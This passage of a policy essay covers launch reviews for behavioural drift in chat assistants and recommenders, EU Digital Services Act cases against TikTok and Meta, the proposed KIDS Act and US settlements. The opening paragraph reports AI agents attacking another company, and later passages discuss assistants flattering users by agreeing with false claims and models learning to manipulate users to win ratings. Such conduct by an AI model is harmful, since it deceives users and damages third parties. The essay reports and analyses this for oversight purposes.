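OpenAI's system cards can't show whether the tests can block a release, because OpenAI publishes a card when it releases a model. If a sycophancy test had blocked a version, outsiders might never hear of it. OpenAI has made behavioural tests binding for another kind of risk. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, it added alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it broadly as a coding agent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It also paused work that didn't meet its new safeguards. So OpenAI can let a behavioural test stop a valuable model, at least after a public incident that harmed another company.

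### Reviews that change decisions

The clearest evidence that a review can stop launches comes from Airbnb, the home rental company. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) describes a system that prevents one team from improving its own metrics at another team's expense. It has three rules:

1. If a metric falls by more than a preset limit, the launch goes to review.
2. The test must be large enough. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in the result, must be below a fixed fraction of that limit, such as 0.8.
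3. For especially sensitive metrics, such as revenue, any statistically significant fall goes to review, however small.

The system flags about 25 experiments a month. The affected teams discuss each one, and the company eventually stops about five of them.

The figures come from an Airbnb data scientist, and they don't show whether the five launches would have done harm or whether their own teams would have dropped them anyway. Airbnb's system also had an advantage that a sycophancy review would lack, because another team has its own reasons to object if a change hurts bookings or fraud detection. No team has targets that suffer when users receive flattering answers, so the company has to create one.

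Spotify also combines several metrics into one launch decision. Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* describes a rule that covers success metrics, guardrails, and checks for clear deterioration and for the quality of the experiment. Setting such a rule before the test leaves managers less room to decide afterwards which result matters.

### One launch, step by step

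A company could build a similar procedure for behavioural drift. American Express's *From Clicks to Trust* (2026), an engineering post, argues that recommenders need launch gates and clear responsibility for deciding when something must stop. It gives no data on whether these measures work, but the parts of such a procedure are easy to specify.

Suppose a new version of a chat assistant raises return visits by 1%, leaves survey satisfaction flat and agrees with false claims by users 12% of the time instead of 8%. The company already keeps a register of every metric used in training, ranking, launch decisions and staff targets. Some of its entries look like this:

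| Metric | Where the company uses it | Owner | Limit for a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return visits | Launch decisions, product team's target | Head of product | Must rise |
| Thumbs-up clicks | Reward signal | Head of training | None |
| Survey satisfaction | Launch decisions | Head of user research | May fall by at most 1% |
| Agreement with false claims | Launch decisions | Head of model behaviour | May rise by at most 2 points, and never above 10% |

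Reviewers can start with the register, which shows that training rewards thumbs-up clicks and that no limit applies to them. The team can then test a version that gives those clicks less weight. The register should also list the signals used to train components other than the main model. In GPT-5, for example, OpenAI continuously trains the component that picks a model for each question, partly on when users switch models and which responses they prefer.

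Each metric has an owner who must sign off on its result. The head of product can't approve the rise in agreement with false claims because she doesn't own that metric. Airbnb's *Eval-driven development* similarly recommends setting launch gates at the start and naming one person to decide when a team disagrees about what counts as a good answer.

The company fixed its limits before the test, and 12% breaks both. If it had waited for the result, someone could have argued that 12% was normal for a friendlier assistant. With 3,000 prompts, the measured rise of 4 points has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so it is clearly above the limit of 2. With only 200 prompts, the margin would be about 6 points, and a team that looked only for statistically significant harm would have found none. Airbnb's second rule would have required a larger test.

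Flat satisfaction doesn't justify the launch, because people may be just as happy with an answer that wrongly agrees with them, at least until they act on it. Flat satisfaction also weakens the argument that return visits rose because the assistant had become more useful.

A reviewer outside the product team then checks the evidence. He might read a sample of the new answers and find that most of the increase concerns medical claims, which would make it more serious. Or he might find that the grader counted polite phrases as agreement, in which case the team should correct the grader and regrade both versions. His pay and promotion must not depend on return visits. They shouldn't depend on how many launches he blocks either, or he will have a reason to block good ones.

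The chief executive can still overrule him, but must give a written reason. If users make ten million false claims a week, the chief executive must explain why 1% more return visits justify having the system agree with about 400,000 more of those claims. The record should also name the person who decided and set a date for checking the result. This makes it harder for anyone to say later that they hadn't known, though it doesn't prevent a bad decision.

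Finally, the company reviews the combined effect of its launches every few months. Ten launches that each added 0.3 points could each stay within the 2-point limit and together raise agreement from 8% to 11%. The 10% ceiling would stop the seventh launch, as long as the company kept using the same prompts and grader.

The product team's targets need to change too. If its bonus depends only on return visits, the team benefits from the new version and loses nothing when that version wrongly agrees with users. The company could count a gain only if the launch passed its guardrails and a comparison with a holdout group still showed the gain a year later. The engineer who proposed shorter answers would then have a better chance of getting her idea scheduled.

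Someone has to decide how much false agreement is acceptable, and none of this shows that 2 points is the right limit. If the company had allowed a rise of 5 points and a ceiling of 15%, this version would have passed.

### What NIST and ISO ask for

Two voluntary frameworks cover parts of this procedure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It recommends that organisations document who is responsible for AI risks and involve independent assessors, or internal experts who didn't build the system, in regular assessments. It also recommends that organisations decide explicitly whether a system should go ahead, and make someone responsible for switching it off if it doesn't behave as intended.

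ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets out how a company should manage its AI systems, and outside auditors can certify that a company meets it. The standard requires the company to assign responsibilities, assess how its AI systems affect people and society, carry out impartial internal audits and have top management review the results periodically.

Both frameworks leave the hardest decisions to the company. Neither sets a limit for sycophancy or says how much engagement a company should give up to reduce it. Neither specifically calls for a register of the metrics used in staff targets or gives a reviewer the power to overrule the head of product. A company could therefore follow both, record the rise from 8% to 12%, decide that the risk was acceptable and launch.

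### Objections

The procedure would slow releases. Larger tests take longer, and each disputed launch needs people's time. Airbnb reduces the delay by allowing looser limits for experiments that include fewer users, so that all experiments finish in a similar time. But this gives teams a reason to test on fewer people if they want to avoid review. A company could reserve the full procedure for changes to training, ranking weights and default settings, and run only the automatic checks on minor changes such as a new button colour.

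More guardrails also cause more false alarms. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of five unrelated guardrails, it will pass all five only 33% of the time. To bring that back to 80%, each guardrail needs a pass rate of about 96%, which takes roughly three-quarters more users. Spotify adjusts for the number of guardrails in this way, and accepts that adding more requires a larger sample. The need for more users is a good reason to choose a few guardrails carefully, but a weaker reason to have none, because missing a real harm is usually worse than delaying a harmless change.

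Airbnb's figures don't show how common false alarms are. About 20 of the 25 experiments flagged each month go ahead, but in some cases the team may have accepted a real loss on one metric in exchange for a larger gain on another.

A more serious objection is that the reviewers could have no power. OpenAI's Model Behavior team was in that position in April 2025. The override records would at least make this visible if reviewers objected to 30 launches and management overruled them every time. If the reviewers never objected, the records would be harder to interpret, because the launches might all have been good or the reviewers might have stopped trying.

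Competitors may make the change even if one company stops it. In October 2025 Turley told OpenAI's staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. If people prefer a more agreeable assistant, a company that refuses to build one may lose them, and no internal procedure can change that. But there is also pressure against agreeableness, since ChatGPT's most vocal users hated the April update.

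Companies can reduce this pressure a little by testing each other's systems. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran alignment tests on each other's leading public models and published the results. A rival's researchers have no reason to protect the other company's return-visit numbers, though they may have a reason to make its model look bad. The results could embarrass a competitor, but they came too late to stop a launch because the models were already public.

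## What do regulators and courts now demand?

Laws can ease the competitive pressure on a company that makes its feed or assistant less engaging, because they bind its rivals too. Europe's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to look for harm from their recommenders, and regulators have begun using it against engagement ranking. In the United States, much of the recent pressure on companies has come from lawsuits, which have mostly led to payments and limits on how teenagers use an app.

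### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Such a platform must:

- assess at least once a year how its service, including its recommender, could harm minors, elections, people's rights or users' mental well-being, and do so before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks
- reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which can include testing and changing the recommender
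- explain in plain language which criteria matter most in its ranking, and why
- offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, which means predicting a person's interests from their data
- pay for an independent audit every year
- keep a compliance team that is independent of the product teams and reports directly to top management
- give approved researchers data for studying these risks.

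Some duties also apply to smaller platforms. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, explains that Article 28 requires every platform open to minors, except those run by small firms, to keep minors safe. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published more than 60 pages of guidelines on how to do this. The recommended measures include changing recommenders so that minors see less harmful content.

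The compliance team resembles the outside reviewer in the launch procedure described earlier, but the DSA doesn't give it a veto over launches. The duty to explain the ranking doesn't cover numerical weights, so a platform that already lists comments among its main criteria could probably raise their weight from 1 to 15 without changing its explanation.

The DSA doesn't mention behavioural drift, but its risk assessment duty is the one most likely to uncover it. An assessment could still miss the combined effect of the thirty small launches that raised the share of angry posts from 10% to 18%. No single launch would have a critical effect, so the platform wouldn't have to assess its risks beforehand. The yearly assessment would reveal the total increase only if the platform compared its current feed with the original one, and the DSA doesn't require a fixed baseline. But platforms must keep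 the documents behind each assessment for at least three years, so an auditor could make some of these comparisons later.

### The Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta

The Commission enforces these duties against the largest platforms. If it suspects a breach after investigating, it issues preliminary findings, which are closer to a formal accusation than a verdict. The company can inspect the evidence and reply, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. The Commission can then issue a final decision and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A case can also end in binding commitments. TikTok settled the advertising transparency part of its case this way in December 2025, according to IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026).

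#### Addictive design, February and July 2026

In the first of the year's findings against TikTok, the Commission took the preliminary view that the company had not properly assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommender could lead to compulsive use. It also provisionally found that TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss and that its parental controls took time and skill to set up. The Commission wanted TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, add effective breaks and adapt the recommender.

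In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. Product teams usually count frequent opening as a success, but if the Commission confirms its view, platforms will have to investigate a rise in it as a possible harm. Such an investigation should catch changes like the sleep-reminder campaign that raised late-night use.

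In July the Commission also told Meta to change the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram, according to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). The same month, the Commission accused TikTok of exposing children to cyberbullying and predatory behaviour.

#### TikTok's "For You" feed, November 2026

The Commission's findings of 6 November are about TikTok's recommender itself. In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, Martin (2026) reports that officials described the findings as the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations and, as far as they knew, the first anywhere.

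The Commission alleges that when someone repeatedly watches or likes weight-loss videos, TikTok's system treats this as a sign of interest and recommends more, creating a feedback loop. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* lists anxiety, lower self-esteem and worse eating disorders among the possible results. Officials deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, and argued that content that seems harmless on its own can do damage when repeated.

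TikTok already tries to break up such runs of similar videos. The Commission considers its methods ineffective, partly because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit requests to see less of something. Suppose a feed adds 0.1 points for every second it expects a user to watch, and subtracts 5 points times the chance that she presses "not interested". A video she is expected to watch for more than 50 seconds would then score above zero even if she were certain to press it.

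| | Expected viewing | Chance of "not interested" | Score | Score with viewing time weighted 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-loss video | 40 seconds | 30% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Gardening video | 20 seconds | 2% | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The weight-loss video wins under the first formula, even though the system expects her to reject it almost one time in three. Halving the weight on viewing time puts gardening first. (These numbers are invented and don't come from TikTok's formula.)

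The Commission suggests going further and dropping viewing time as a signal. It also suggests relying more on explicit preferences, making user controls easier to find and use, and regularly testing the algorithm.

The two-selves model gives some support for dropping viewing time as a signal, since content that is harder to stop watching lengthens viewing without making the user better off. But dropping it wouldn't end the loop for someone who also likes the weight-loss videos or sincerely asks for more. The system would also know much less about most people, because they rarely press any button. TikTok could find out how much this matters with an A/B test that measures exposure to these videos as well as time spent.

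Investigators used TikTok's internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. An official told journalists that the investigators had not needed the exact algorithm. This is plausible, because they can check whether the "not interested" button works by observing what the feed does after someone presses it. It's harder to learn from a sample of videos how much the feed affects people's mental health. The Commission keeps its specific testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which makes the evidence hard for outsiders to judge.

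TikTok rejected the findings, telling Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives users direct control over what they see, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. But Martin reports that TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of the problems. The Commission says the company did not analyse them properly or set suitable safeguards.

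None of these findings was final when the Commission announced it.

### The proposed EU KIDS Act

On 17 September 2026, the Commission proposed another law, the EU KIDS Act, which would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule.

Because of the word "solely", a platform could keep its present formula, add a survey prediction with a tiny weight, and claim to comply. To prevent this, the final text would need to limit the influence of engagement or require the platform to show that the other signals change what children see.

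National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act* reports that the proposal would also ban independent accounts for under-15s on social networks and video platforms with "risky" functions. Parents could set up limited accounts for 13- and 14-year-olds, with at most an hour's use a day. Providers of companion and general-purpose chatbots would have to test and monitor their systems, although small firms would be exempt from some monitoring. A second National Law Review article, also titled *EU KIDS Act*, adds that chatbot providers would have to guard against emotional dependency and inappropriate use of what a chatbot remembers about a child. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

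The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposal, and they may change it. The proposal overlaps with the DSA and with a planned Digital Fairness Act, which Galissaire expects to cover many of the same design practices.

### The Los Angeles verdict and Meta's settlement

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube in the case that revealed Meta's messages about "tweens". Both companies said they would appeal. Damages in a case like this compensate one person and don't require a company to change how it ranks content, but they can influence design if many similar cases follow. Thousands of claims by individuals and school districts remain open, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

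A larger case began in Oakland in August. Four states, representing a wider group, accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and hiding the risks. They wanted changes to the platforms and roughly $200 billion in penalties. Meta denied the allegations and settled in the second week of the trial.

Meta agreed to pay up to about $17 billion over ten years (some reports say $18 billion) in a settlement with state attorneys general. That averages less than 1% of its 2025 revenue per year. Chief District Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement, according to AEI's *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*.

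The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) summarises the terms for users under 18:

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Daily use | Two-hour limit, which only a parent can lift |
| Night use | Block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift |
| Notifications | Off by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours |
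| Like counts | Hidden |
| Cosmetic-procedure filters | Banned |
| Reports of harmful content | Response to 90% within six hours |
| Feed | Option of one without personalisation |

None of these terms limits what Meta may optimise in the personalised feed. The daily limit removes the incentive to keep a teenager online for a third hour, but Meta could still train its ranking to raise her use from 40 minutes a day to two hours. The unpersonalised feed would avoid this, but she would have to choose it, whereas the time limits apply by default. Few Twitter users opted out of the ranked feed.

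The settlement gives an independent auditor access to Meta's staff, systems and data, except for legally privileged material. The auditor will report to a committee of state attorneys general and publish summaries, and the courts can enforce the terms, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that the auditor will assess both whether Meta has introduced the safety features and how effective they are.

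It will be difficult to measure how well the limits work if Meta introduces them for every teenager at once. The auditor could then only compare use before and after the change, and a fall in night use might come from the start of the school year. Introducing the limits in different states on randomly chosen dates would allow a better comparison.

Some of the agreement's terms also depend on what competitors do. If other platforms accept similar terms, the default limit falls to one hour and the night block expands to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta said about $5.3 billion of the payment depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar features and paying the same amount between them. Its chief legal officer argued that the framework's success depends on other platforms following, according to WYSO's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). These conditions give Meta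 a commercial reason to want its rivals restricted, but teenagers get the weaker limits if the rivals refuse.

TikTok reached its own settlement in September, agreeing to pay Alabama at least $100 million and to adopt time limits and other restrictions for teenagers. Commission officials said their "For You" case addresses the recommendation system in more depth than that settlement does.

### Laws on feeds and chatbots

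In 2024, California and New York passed laws that require platforms to get a parent's consent before showing a minor an "addictive feed", which broadly means a feed that recommends posts using data about the minor. A federal appeals court let most of California's law stand in September 2025, and the law's age-checking requirement starts in January 2027. New York's attorney general published draft rules for that state's law in September 2025, and the law takes effect 180 days after she finalises them.

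These laws define an addictive feed by the data it uses, largely regardless of what the platform optimises for. A feed that ranked posts by a teenager's survey answers could need consent, while an unpersonalised list of the most provocative posts might not.

Both states also regulate companion chatbots, New York since November 2025 and California since January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. An early draft of California's law would also have required operators to stop chatbots from encouraging more use through unpredictable rewards. Legislators removed that requirement, the one most closely related to engagement optimisation.

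China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft, published in December 2025, went further than the American laws. It banned providers from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal, and required them to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to assess how dependent their users had become.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban can apply even if distortion was not the objective. This matters for models like the one in Williams and colleagues' simulations, which learned to manipulate users because training rewarded good ratings. Ordinary flattery is unlikely to fall under the ban, because a regulator would have to show that it distorted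 someone's decisions and that significant harm was at least likely.

### Which rules require companies to measure drift?

A ban on night-time notifications is easy to check, because anyone with a test account can see whether they arrive. But it doesn't require the company to find out how its next update affects users. Other rules do require some measurement, though none clearly requires comparing every version with a fixed baseline.

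| Rule | Measurement it requires | Practices it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Yearly risk assessment and audit | Offering only feeds based on profiling |
| EU KIDS Act (proposal) | Testing and monitoring of chatbots | Ranking for children by engagement alone |
| Meta's settlement | Auditor's assessment of safety features | Teenagers' hours, notifications and like counts |
| California and New York feed laws | None of the feed's effects | Personalised feeds for minors without consent |
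| California and New York chatbot laws | In California, yearly counts of crisis referrals from 2027 | Hiding that the chatbot is a machine |
| China's rules (as drafted) | Assessment of users' dependence | Addiction as a design goal |
| EU AI Act's manipulation ban | None specific to drift | Harmful manipulation |

A company that is required to measure risks can document them without doing enough to reduce them. If the Commission is right, TikTok did this in its risk assessments. Specific requirements would help, such as using a fixed set of test accounts, reporting the same measures every year, and acting when a measure passes a set limit.

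Others can also use a company's measurements as evidence against it. Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American, took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of content about sadness and suicide. According to Martin, Bloomberg reported that an internal TikTok review found Nasca was in a control group of about 10% of users. The company had withheld from this group changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Senators demanded answers from TikTok in August 2026.

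Companies need not stop using holdout groups because of this case, but 10% of TikTok's users is many millions of people, far more than such a test needs. Regulators could let companies withhold safety features from a test group only if the group is small, the test is brief and no minors are included. If regulators instead treated every such test as an admission of guilt, companies would have a reason not to measure what their safety features do.

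### Objections

#### Free speech

American platforms argue that ordering posts is speech, like a newspaper editor's choice of front page. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court agreed that a platform's choices under its own content standards can be protected expression. The majority said it was not deciding whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to how users behave.

This distinction could weaken the free-speech defence for feeds that rank posts almost entirely by engagement. If a company says that its algorithm merely gives people what they click on, it can less easily claim that the order of the posts expresses its own views. Most feeds also demote posts the company considers low-quality, so courts will have to decide how much of the ranking is expressive.

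The appeals court left most of California's feed law in place but blocked, on free-speech grounds, its rule on hiding like counts from minors. Meta has now agreed in a settlement to hide them anyway. A settlement can include terms that a legislature might not be able to impose, but because Meta consented, this one doesn't establish that such terms would survive a legal challenge.

Users have an interest in speech too. In some videos about eating disorders, people describe their recovery, and a crude diversity rule could hide these videos from viewers who want them.

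#### Weak proof of harm

Defenders of the platforms can also cite experiments that found little average effect on well-being, such as the seven-week study of X's feed, but a small average effect is compatible with serious harm to a few people. If a feed lowered well-being by one standard deviation for 2% of users, a test would need about 40,000 people per group to detect it. The X study had fewer than 5,000 in total.

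Harm this rare is also hard for an individual plaintiff to prove. Even if a test found that 2% of users were harmed, it wouldn't show that she was one of them. Her lawyers would need other evidence, such as her viewing history and medical records, but even these may not show that the videos harmed her, since a teenager may watch sad videos because she is already unhappy.

The DSA avoids part of this problem by requiring platforms to assess and reduce risks before anyone has proved an individual injury. That is reasonable when the company holds most of the data and the possible harm is severe. But it could also let a regulator demand costly changes on weak evidence, which is a good reason to require tests of whether the changes help.

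#### Regulators as product designers

The Commission comes close to designing TikTok's recommender when it suggests that the company stop using viewing time as a signal. Regulators know less than the company about how the parts of the system interact, and a rule about one signal can go out of date. If TikTok replaced viewing time with a prediction of whether someone will watch the next video, it could comply with a narrowly written ban and keep most of the feedback loop.

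Supporters of specific rules can reply that TikTok had years to find its own solution. The DSA's general duties let the company choose its own safeguards, and the Commission found them ineffective. The Commission's suggestions also do not bind TikTok at this stage.

Regulators could instead set a limit on the outcome. They might require that a test account that presses "not interested" on twenty weight-loss videos sees at least 80% fewer such videos over the next two weeks. TikTok could choose how to meet the limit, but would have to repeat the test after each major update. The regulator would also need to check a random sample of real feeds, in case TikTok met the limit only on test accounts.
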